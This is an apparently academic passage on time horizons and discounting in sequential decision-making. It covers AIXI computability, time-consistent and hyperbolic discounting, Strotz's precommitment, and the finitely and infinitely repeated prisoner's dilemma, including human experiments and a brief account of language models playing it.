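Their answer consists of five axioms. Four are the standard ones from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The fifth concerns time: adding the same step t to the front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that the utility u of a history h obeys

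$$u(t\text{ followed by }h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor is then part of the goal, and the person's preferences determine it. If γ(t) is 1 at every step, the agent compares undiscounted totals. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a value of 0 at the end of each round splits a task into episodes.

This reply defends summed reward but gives little support to a constant γ. Bowling and colleagues accept Pitis's point that a constant factor can't express every reasonable preference. Their result also doesn't remove the difficulty with approximation. With a constant γ below 1, their test ranks restricted policies by their value from the start of the agent's life, the weighting that Naik and colleagues reject. With γ(t) equal to 1 throughout, the test can't rank the two streams that alternate between 0 and 3. The axioms require a preference or indifference between any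 two finite histories, but that doesn't guarantee a ranking of endless ones.

### What endlessness costs in computability

So far the agent could calculate each criterion exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) ask in *On the Computability of AIXI* whether this still holds for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which must also learn which environment it is in.

A function is computable if a program can produce its value to any desired accuracy and then stop. It is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the value. A user can interrupt such a program at any time and take its latest guess, but cannot tell how close that guess is to the true value. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approximate it.

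No program can compute AIXI's policy for an endless discounted sum, and no single program can compute its policy for every fixed time limit given as input. If such a program existed, a computable environment could use it to simulate AIXI, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI gives every computable environment some weight from the start, including this one. If it followed its own policy, it would learn to expect almost no reward, while the weight on this environment would still make a deviation worth more. It would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

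Two features of AIXI prevent it from being even limit computable. The first is that actions can tie. If two actions differ in value, a program that calculates both values with increasing accuracy will eventually identify the better one, but if the values are equal, it can never confirm the tie. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring only an ε-optimal policy, one whose value after every history is less than ε below the best possible.

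The other obstacle comes from the endless horizon. Some of the environments that AIXI considers may stop producing observations, which amounts to the world ending. The original definition counts a reward only if the history containing it continues for ever. A program that applied this definition would have to work out which environments never end, and it cannot do that from a finite number of observations.

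The original definition also leads to strange choices. In one environment, action α gives a reward of 1 and the world then ends, while action β gives a tiny reward and the world continues for ever without further reward. The original definition assigns α a value of 0, so the agent chooses β. Leike and Hutter replace it with a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world ends later. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, so a program can approximate the value from below.

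The table gives an upper bound on how hard each version is to compute. Each level above limit computable requires a hypothetical device that solves problems no program at the level below can solve.

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment, which never ends; fixed limit or discounted endless sum | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed limit | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
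| AIXI with a discounted endless sum, original definition | Two levels above | One level above |
| AIXI with a discounted endless sum, new definition | One level above | Limit computable |

For an agent that knows its environment, an endless discounted sum is no harder than a fixed limit, because the agent can ignore all rewards after the point where the remaining weight is below ε/2. For AIXI, the original definition makes an endless sum one level harder than a fixed limit. Leike and Hutter prove that under that definition, with an endless sum, even the ε-optimal agent is not limit computable for some choices of the reference machine that determines AIXI's weights. The new definition removes the extra level, so an ε-optimal AIXI with an endless sum is limit computable for every reference machine.

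For any one fixed limit m, only finitely many policies differ within the first m steps, so some program contains the best one as a finite lookup table. The level in the table for a fixed limit describes the harder task of finding the best policy when m is supplied as an input. Leike and Hutter also show that ε can shrink towards 0 as the agent ages, at any computable rate, without making the task harder. A program for the ε-optimal agent will then settle on an action after every history, but it can't indicate when that action is final.

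## Limits that move with the agent, and plans that are never carried out

The criteria so far rank an agent's options at a single moment. An agent that replans at every step reapplies its criterion each time, and the new ranking can contradict the old one. In the fortress, a defender with a rolling limit of 12 steps always planned to capture at the next step and never did. Putting off the capture saved the game, but in other environments an agent that keeps putting off its plan gets no reward at all.

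### A limit that moves one step at a time

An agent is time-consistent if, when nothing unexpected happens, it still prefers at each later step the plan it made earlier. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, make this exact. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. At step k it maximises the expected value of

$$V_k=\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}d^k_t\,r_t$$

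The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the weights of all steps up to that point give the same best policies. An agent with inconsistent weights may still never change its plan, because the weights can fail this definition in one environment and the agent may be in another.

Suppose an agent with a rolling limit of two steps faces Hutter's stopping problem, in which stopping at step k pays (k−1)/k once and waiting pays nothing. At step k it can stop now or wait and stop at the next step, and it compares

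$$\frac{k-1}{k}\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{k}{k+1}$$

At step k, waiting one more step before stopping increases the reward by 1/(k(k+1)), so the agent waits. At step 1 it plans to stop at step 2 for a reward of 1/2. At step 2 its limit now includes step 3, where stopping gives a reward of 2/3, so it waits again. It does this at every step and gets a total reward of 0. A longer rolling limit only makes it plan to stop later. An agent that counts only the present reward does better, because it stops at step 2 and gets 1/2.

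A fixed limit m avoids the problem because stopping at step m beats stopping earlier, whichever step the agent is at when it compares them. With a constant discount factor γ, stopping at step t is worth $\gamma^{t-k}(t-1)/t$ at step k. Moving on by one step divides all these values by γ, which leaves their order unchanged. The agent waits at step k only while

$$\gamma>1-\frac{1}{k^2}$$

At γ = 0.9 this first fails at step 4, so the agent plans from the start to stop there, and it does, receiving a reward of 0.75.

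### Hyperbolic weights

Economists often describe people with hyperbolic weights, which depend on the delay t − k as follows:

$$d^k_t=\frac{1}{1+\kappa(t-k)}$$

A larger κ makes the agent more impatient. The weights fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so a day's delay matters a great deal today and very little a month from now. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example of the reversal this can explain. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, the values are:

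| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110, one day later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| 10 | 33.33 | 34.38 | $110 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | Tie |
| 1 | 83.33 | 78.57 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |

The preference reverses between day 0 and day 30 for any κ above 0.1, but never with a constant γ, because the comparison is then always between 100 and 110γ.

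In the stopping problem, hyperbolic weights do much less harm than a rolling limit, and they make the agent stop earlier than it planned instead of putting off stopping. With κ = 0.03, the agent plans at step 1 to stop at step 7, but at step 6 it prefers the immediate reward to a slightly larger one a step later, so it stops.

| Weights | Stopping step planned at step 1 | Actual stopping step | Reward |
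|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, m = 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Rolling limit, h = 2 | 2 | Never | 0 |
| Constant γ = 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.03 | 7 | 6 | 0.83 |

### Which weights keep plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter prove that weights are time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

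As the agent ages, it may scale all its remaining weights by the same positive factor but may not change their ratios. One direction of the proof is immediate, since multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking.

Conversely, suppose the ratio of a later date's weight to an earlier date's weight changes as the agent ages. If the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at the later date and a reward of r at the earlier one, with r between the old ratio and the new one, it prefers one option when young and the other when older. In the dollar example, the weight of day 31 is 0.97 times that of day 30 when seen from day 0, but 0.83 times when seen from day 30. The ratio of the payments, 100/110 or about 0.91, lies in between. With a rolling limit of two steps, the weight of step 3 relative to step 2 is 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 2, so any r between 0 and 1 produces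 a reversal.

The economist Robert Strotz had proved a special case half a century earlier, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a person whose weights depend only on how far away a reward is. Moving forward one step then shifts all the weights by one step. The ratios between the weights on future rewards stay the same only if each weight is the same multiple of the one before it, which is discounting at a constant rate. In a footnote, Strotz treats a horizon that moves with the present as a weight that drops to zero beyond a certain distance, so his result also covers the rolling limit.

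### A horizon that grows with age

Strotz's result that only constant discounting is stable assumes that a reward's weight depends on how far away the reward is in time. If the weight depends on the reward's date instead, the agent can start with any list of weights, keep it for life, and satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

Hutter's quadratic weights, whose effective horizon grows with the agent's age, are an example. The weight of step t+1 is t/(t+2) times that of step t. This ratio is 0.33 for steps 1 and 2, 0.83 for steps 10 and 11, and 0.98 for steps 100 and 101. An agent at step 100 therefore discounts a one-step delay far less than it did at step 1. But it has used the ratio 0.98 for steps 100 and 101 since step 1, so it has no reason to revise its plan for them.

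Hutter points out that planning with a constant γ at each step, but raising that constant as the agent ages, does not work. Suppose the agent plans with γ = 0.5 at step 1 and with γ = 0.9 from step 2 onward, and must choose between a reward of 1 at step 2 and a reward of 1.5 at step 3. At step 1 it values these rewards at 0.5 and 0.375, so it plans to take the reward of 1. At step 2 it values them at 1 and 1.35, so it waits instead. To plan consistently, it should already have used 0.9 at step 1 for the interval between steps 2 and 3.

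*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that economists had often conflated. Preferences are stationary if delaying two payments by the same amount of time leaves their ranking unchanged. They are time-invariant if the ranking stays the same when the date of the decision moves along with the payments. They are time-consistent if the ranking stays the same when only the date of the decision moves. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose a person's preferences are time-invariant and time-consistent. Delaying the decision and both payments by the same amount leaves her ranking unchanged, and so does then moving the decision back to its original date. Together, these two changes delay only the payments, so her preferences are also stationary.

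| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rolling limit of two or more steps, or hyperbolic weights | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed limit, or quadratic weights | No | No | Yes |
| Constant γ at each age, but a different γ at different ages | Yes | No | No |

Millner and Heal (2018) make the same point about economic theory, where some economists had used "time consistency" to mean the combination of stationarity and time invariance, which is a stronger requirement.

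This distinction affects how to interpret experiments on people. Someone who says today that she would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, has shown only that her preferences aren't stationary. To learn whether she changes her mind, an experimenter has to ask again on day 30. Halevy did this with students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between an earlier payment and one a week later. They first made this choice for payments starting at once and for payments starting in four or five weeks, then chose again when those weeks had passed. At least half of the 176 students in the analysis were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, like the agent in the last row of the table. Halevy suggests that a changing need for cash may account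 for some of this. Hyperbolic weights can't explain why those students changed their minds, because such weights aren't stationary.

### Small inconsistencies are cheap

No real program keeps its weights exactly constant, since it rounds numbers and cuts its search short. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage. Define the regret as the value the agent loses, by the weights of step 1, because it replans at every step instead of keeping its best initial plan. With rewards between 0 and 1,

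$$\text{regret}\le\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\ \sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty}\left|d^k_i-d^{k+1}_i\right|$$

where T is the first step from which all remaining rewards are worth at most ε by the weights of step 1. The inner sum measures how much the weights change in one step, so small changes cause little regret.

Suppose a program uses time-consistent weights with a finite total but looks only N steps ahead. Each time it moves forward, its search includes one new step, and its regret is at most the total weight of roughly the N steps after its first limit. For γ = 0.95 and N = 90, this bound is less than one per cent of the total weight. That is no more than Leike's bound for a single search, so the errors do not build up when the program repeats the search at every step.

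The bound is uninformative for an undiscounted agent with a rolling limit of h steps. Each newly visible step has a weight of 1, so the bound is h, which is the most the agent could have earned within its limit. In the stopping problem, a little discounting (γ = 0.9) is enough to make an agent that looks only two steps ahead stop at step 4, as it would with an infinite sum.

Lattimore and Hutter remark that programs for games such as chess resemble agents with a rolling limit, because they search to a fixed depth, but that serious inconsistency seems rare in them. They presume that most games don't reward waiting the way the stopping problem does. As Hutter notes, chess programs also estimate the value of the positions where their search ends. The agent in the stopping problem has no such estimate.

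### Playing against one's later selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each step. The player at step k chooses only the action at step k and judges the whole stream of rewards by that step's weights.

In their example, the weights for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2 at the first step. At the second step, the weights for steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, which ends the game, or go on for a reward of 1. If it goes on, it chooses at step 2 between a reward of 3 immediately and a reward of 1 followed by a reward of 3.

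| Course of action | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Go on, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects a value of 9. At step 2 it prefers the immediate reward of 3, so it ends up with a value of 5 by its original weights. An agent that reasons backward from the end sees that continuing leads to 5, so it takes the reward of 4 instead, for a value of 8.

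Such reasoning leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no player, after any history, can gain by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists if each player gives vanishing value to rewards in the distant future. They cut the rewards off after n steps, find an equilibrium by working backward from the last step, and let n grow. Since there are finitely many actions, a subsequence of these policies converges, and its limit is an equilibrium of the endless game. Taking a limit of policies failed for Hutter's agent without a time limit, which gave a reward full weight however late it came. It works here because a player loses almost nothing from changes far in the future.

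An agent that foresees its changes of mind may behave unlike any agent with a single set of weights. If the tempting 3 at step 2 were a 1, the agent would wait at that step, so at step 1 it would go on and receive 1, 1, 3. In both versions it could in principle have had 4, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 3, but it takes the first when the temptation is there and the second when it isn't. No fixed weights rank the two streams both ways. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a single environment in which chance decides which version the agent faces.

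The main weakness of the method is that there may be several equilibria. In their version of the stopping problem, stopping pays 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. With a rolling limit of two steps, the only two equilibria are to stop at every odd step and to stop at every even step. Each player waits if the next one will stop, and otherwise stops, because it gives no weight to anything after the next step.

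Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose the even policy, since 2/3 is better than 1/2. But the player at step 2 can reason the same way, because it would get 2/3 by stopping and 3/4 by switching to the odd policy, under which it waits and the third player stops. If every player may choose the equilibrium it likes best, the agent again waits for ever. Preventing this requires a further rule that holds the agent to its first choice, and Lattimore and Hutter list how players should settle on an equilibrium as an open question. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) reports a similar indeterminacy in a model of economic growth with a changing discount rate. The approach is still used, however. *Variance strikes back* (2025) applies it to games among several players whose preferences each change over time, and *Markov Decision Processes with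 Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) applies it to a single agent whose γ varies.

### Strotz's two strategies

Strotz had already described both ways of coping. His consumer divides a fixed stock of goods over time and revises the division as time passes. If the consumer does not notice these revisions, Strotz calls him a spendthrift. If he does notice, he can plan consistently, which means finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", or precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them.

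Strotz's method for consistent planning is to replace the consumer's true weights with a constant discount rate, equal to the rate at which those weights fall at the present moment. For hyperbolic weights with κ = 0.2 per day, this gives a discount factor of about 0.82 a day, so a reward 30 days away has a weight of 0.0025 instead of the true 0.14. This planner never counts on the $110, because he values it below the $100 at every date. The method doesn't carry over to Lattimore and Hutter's setting, where a foresighted agent's choices may not match any fixed weights. Economists after Strotz, beginning with Robert Pollak and with Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, developed consistent planning as a game among successive selves.

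Precommitment does better than foresight alone when judged by the weights of the self that makes the commitment. In the example with the three courses of action, an agent that could bind itself at step 1 to wait at step 2 would get 9, whereas foresight alone gets it 8. It should be willing to lose up to 1 by these weights, or half a unit of reward at step 1, to be able to bind itself. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he earned less interest that way. He thought that people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. An agent can bind itself only if its environment provides a way to do so, whereas planning around its later choices requires only that it know what its later weights will be.

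### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Some apparent reversals of preference are harmless. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not two days running. She wants wine today, having had none yesterday, but doesn't want any in ten days, because she knows she will have some in nine. When the tenth day comes she still doesn't want it, so she has not changed her mind. Her preference for wine depends on whether she had some the day before, and a reward that depends on the history represents this without any change in the weights. Schwarz is not entirely convinced that time inconsistency is irrational even when it is real.

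The usual argument that changing weights are irrational uses a series of trades. Suppose the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2 owns a claim to $100 on day 30. On day 0 it will pay 50 cents to exchange this for $110 on day 31. On day 30 it will pay $5 to change back. It then has its original claim and $5.50 less. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* lists exposure to such sure losses, known as Dutch books, among the problems of agents with changing tastes. But an agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first, so this is an argument against naivety more than against changing weights.

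Strotz took this view. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with his later self, as long as he takes the conflict into account. He also doubted that anyone could say which self's weights should count, since a person over time is like a series of different people. The choice of weights matters in the example with values 8, 5 and 9, where going on and taking the 3 is the worst course by the weights at step 1 and the best by the weights at step 2.

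The stopping problem with a rolling limit needs no such judgment, because waiting for ever is a mistake by any of the agent's own standards. If the agent never stops, each of its selves gets 0. If it stopped at step 2, its selves at steps 1 and 2 would be better off and none of the others would be worse off.

In the fortress, precommitment would make the defender lose. A defender with a rolling limit of 20 steps plans at step 1 to capture at step 10. If it could bind itself to that plan, it would collect its 11 points and be mated at step 21, just outside the limit. Without precommitment, it holds the draw. A defender with foresight also draws, because capturing is worth −89 to whichever self does it. Every self therefore refuses, and the defender correctly expects 0.

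Consistency does not guarantee a good result either. The undiscounted infinite sum meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition because it gives every reward a weight of 1 at every age, but it has no best stopping step. Quadratic weights also meet the condition, but an agent using them stops at step 2 for a reward of 0.5. The hyperbolic agent that planned to stop at step 7 but stopped at step 6 received more, 0.83, despite being inconsistent.

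## Repeated games with and without a known last round

When an agent faces another reward maximiser, a time limit also changes what each player expects the other to do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's reward, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
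|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting gives a player 2 more reward than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other player defects. Two reward maximisers therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

### A known last round

Suppose the players meet for N rounds, both know N, and each maximises its own total. Backward induction solves this game by starting from the last round. In round N there is no later round to influence, so both players defect whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round N−1 can change round N, so only the immediate reward matters, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, each player therefore gets 1,000 points instead of the 3,000 each would get if both always cooperated.

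In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, note that when the game is played for any finite number of rounds, every equilibrium leads to defection in every round.

Cooperation unravels completely only if both players reason this way, each expecting the other to defect near the end and trying to defect first. Suppose instead that the partner is a machine that plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the other player defects and always defects after that. Against it, an agent with a fixed limit of N cooperates for N−1 rounds and defects only in the last, for a total of 3N+2. An agent with a rolling limit of two or more steps always plans to defect at the last step it counts, but like the fortress defender with a limit of 12, it never reaches that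 step, so it always cooperates.

### A random last round

Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, which works like a discount factor. If both players follow grim trigger, each expects a total of 3/(1−δ). A player who defects gets 5 immediately and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5$$

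If each player threatens to answer a defection by defecting forever, defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it isn't profitable if the players expect at least one more round. The threat is credible because neither player can gain by cooperating alone once both are defecting.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with probability δ = 0.5, two reward maximisers can cooperate throughout for some payoffs, even though the game lasts only two rounds on average. If both know that the game will last exactly a million rounds, they cannot sustain cooperation. Each would defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

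Cooperation is only one possible outcome. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium almost any pair of average rewards that their actions can produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other can hold it to. In this game that minimum is 1. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the theorem holds for two players with discounting, even if players can make only threats they would be willing to carry out.

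The theorem's weakness is that it permits so many outcomes. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ. When δ is at least 0.25, the players can also take turns in equilibrium, with one defecting while the other cooperates. If δ is close enough to 1, one player might cooperate in every round while the other cooperates in only 34 out of 100, giving them long-run average payoffs of 1.02 and 4.32 respectively. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) quotes a later admission by Fudenberg and Maskin that "the theory does not make sharp predictions".

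Without discounting, the range of equilibrium outcomes depends on how the players rank infinite sequences of rewards. Average reward allows more equilibria than the overtaking criterion, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out, because a player who maximises its average reward has a reason to deviate only if it gains in infinitely many rounds.

### Why long games do not approach endless ones

For every N, the average reward in equilibrium is 1 per round, so the limit as N grows is also 1. In the endless game, it can be 3. The backward argument starts at the last round and covers every earlier round, however large N is, but an endless game has no last round to start from.

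Hutter's stopping problem had a similar gap between the finite and endless versions, but there the limit of the best finite-horizon policies was a bad policy for the endless problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, the limiting policy is to always defect, which is still an equilibrium of the endless game, but the finite games have none of the endless game's other equilibria.

The gap arises because the single round has only one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin cite earlier results for games whose single round has several equilibria. In those games, players can reward or punish each other through the equilibrium they play at the end, so even a finite number of repetitions can allow a wide range of outcomes.

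Both players must also know the exact length, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible in a finite game.

### Slight doubt about the other player

Kreps and colleagues keep the known last round but change what one player believes. That player, Column, thinks there is a small probability q that the other player, Row, can only play tit for tat, a policy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Otherwise Row is an ordinary reward maximiser.

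The proof is easier to follow if we subtract 1 from every reward and halve the result. Each player then gets 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and one who cooperates against a defector gets −0.5.

If Row makes a move that tit for tat would not make, Row reveals that it is a maximiser. Backward induction then applies, and both players get 0 in every remaining round. Row can therefore gain at most 2 by making such a move.

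Row can earn much more by imitating tit for tat. If Column has just cooperated and n rounds remain, it can keep cooperating until Row defects, then defect in every round after that. This earns n if Row really is tit for tat and loses at most 0.5 otherwise, so Column expects at least qn − 0.5. If Row imitates tit for tat, Row's total stays within 2.5 of Column's, because Row answers each of Column's defections with one of its own. Row therefore expects at least q(n−1) − 3.5, even if Column has just defected.

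If Column has just cooperated, Row can cooperate now, at a cost of no more than 0.5, and continue the imitation with n−1 rounds left. This is better than giving itself away when

$$-0.5+q(n-2)-3.5>2\qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad n>2+\frac{6}{q}$$

With q at 1 per cent, Row imitates tit for tat as long as more than 602 rounds remain. Column may still defect occasionally, but the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that does not depend on N. If the players reach an equilibrium and no other equilibrium would be better for both, nobody defects while more than 603 rounds remain. In such an equilibrium of a 10,000-round game, they cooperate for at least the first 9,397 rounds, and as N grows the average reward approaches 3 on the original scale. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

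The doubt that sustains cooperation can be very indirect. Column can even know that Row is a maximiser, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows. Row then imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column acts as if deceived because it also profits.

The kind of doubt matters, however. If each player suspects only that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation enough not to exploit it, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, and it requires doubt on both sides. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a theorist can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing a suitable kind of irrational opponent, however small the probability of meeting that opponent. Slight doubt thus makes long finite games resemble endless ones, but it also brings back the problem of too many equilibria.

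### Fixed length against random ending in the laboratory

If people cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue, they may be responding to the lack of a known last round or to the game's greater expected length. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two explanations with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued, and the probability of continuing, δ, was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew that the game would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, which are the average lengths under those three values of δ. No two students met in more than one game, and each was paid a fixed fee plus an amount proportional to their points.

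The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated, leaving out each student's first three games in each condition.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| Known, 1 round | 10.3 | – | – | – |
| Random, δ = 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Known, 2 rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |
| Random, δ = 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
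| Known, 4 rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

In round 1, both games in each matched pair have the same expected number of rounds, so the difference comes from the way the game ends. Overestimating the length of the random games probably doesn't explain it, since 92.7 per cent of subjects in an additional experiment estimated that length correctly or too low.

Dal Bó also tested whether the threshold for δ matters. He used two games that both paid 100 for defecting against a cooperator and 10 for cooperating against a defector. One paid 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, while the other paid 75 and 45. The formula above gives one game a threshold below 1/2 and the other a threshold above it.

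| | Game with 65 and 35 | Game with 75 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ for steady cooperation | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest δ for taking turns | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Both cooperated, at δ = 1/2 | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| Only one cooperated, at δ = 1/2 | 28.6% | 25.5% |

Mutual cooperation was six times as common where it could be an equilibrium. The difference in the last row is also in the predicted direction but is not statistically significant.

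Even where the theory allowed it, most pairs did not cooperate. Cooperation also depended on what the students had just played. At δ = 1/2, 38 per cent cooperated after playing with δ = 3/4, but only 15 per cent after playing single rounds. One would expect this if several equilibria exist and players have to guess which one others will follow. Dal Bó and Fréchette later had each subject play between 23 and 77 games with random endings. Cooperation fell to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium, but in an earlier version of their paper they stress that even experienced subjects often failed to cooperate where it could be one.

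### How experienced players approach a known end

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in games of known length, yet a third of Dal Bó's students began the four-round game by cooperating. Earlier studies disagreed about whether experience removes such cooperation. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five experiments with 340 subjects. With experience, average cooperation fell in games of two or four rounds and rose in most games of eight or ten rounds. In a ten-round experiment by Andreoni and Miller, first-round cooperation rose from 36 per cent in the first game to 86 per cent in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14 per cent to zero.

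Embrey and colleagues explain the pattern by two kinds of learning. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner does too, and defect from then on. This raises cooperation early in the game. But the best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round m is to start in round m−1, so players slowly shift to defecting earlier.

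A longer game also makes it less risky to begin by cooperating. Suppose a player considers only grim trigger and permanent defection, and believes that the partner follows grim trigger with probability p. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a known length of H rounds, grim trigger is better when

$$p>\frac{1}{2H-3}$$

The required p is 20 per cent for four rounds and about 6 per cent for ten. It falls because a longer game offers more rounds of mutual cooperation, while a player who cooperates with a defector loses only once.

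Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment at New York University to separate this effect from the difficulty of reasoning backward through many rounds. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the rewards made cooperation either easy or difficult. The researchers chose the rewards so that the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game required the same p. Each subject played 20 or 30 games of one type.

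| Game | Required p | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Round 1, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games with the same p, although one was twice as long. Length therefore seems to matter mainly by making cooperation more valuable.

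In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated many more games. After 1,000 simulated games, more than 80 per cent of players still cooperated in the first round of the easy eight-round game. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. The simulated figures depend on the model, since no subject played more than 30 games.

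### Language models as players

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told the models to maximise their total score, and ended the game after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent. The probability of another round, δ, was therefore 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25, and only the last is below the threshold for steady cooperation. Google's Gemini models turned to defection as the expected game became shorter, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly against hostile opponents.

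A model may mention the horizon but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one game with δ = 0.75, Gemini defected, citing the 25 per cent chance of ending as a reason to put short-term points first. Its opponent played tit for tat but forgave one defection in ten. If Gemini had defected in the previous round, returning to cooperation would have been worth about 9.3 expected points, compared with 5.6 for continuing to defect. Gemini had no access to its opponent's policy, but a 25 per cent chance of ending was not in itself a good reason to defect.

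Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, ran Dal Bó's comparison of random and known endings on six models. Like people, the models cooperated more when future rounds were possible, but they responded less flexibly to changes in the game. Neither result is strong evidence about newer models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main conditions only once.

### What human players can show about ideal ones

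Backward induction is a proof about players who maximise only their own rewards and are certain that the other does too, so human cooperation before a known end shows that at least one of these assumptions fails for people, not that the proof is wrong. Altruism alone is an unlikely explanation for experienced players, since only 3 or 4 per cent of them still cooperated in the last round at New York University. Doubt about the partner fits the evidence better, and Andreoni and Miller report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the model of Kreps and colleagues predicted their subjects' behaviour well. But that model treats beliefs about the population as fixed, while Embrey and colleagues found that their subjects' beliefs changed considerably from game to game.

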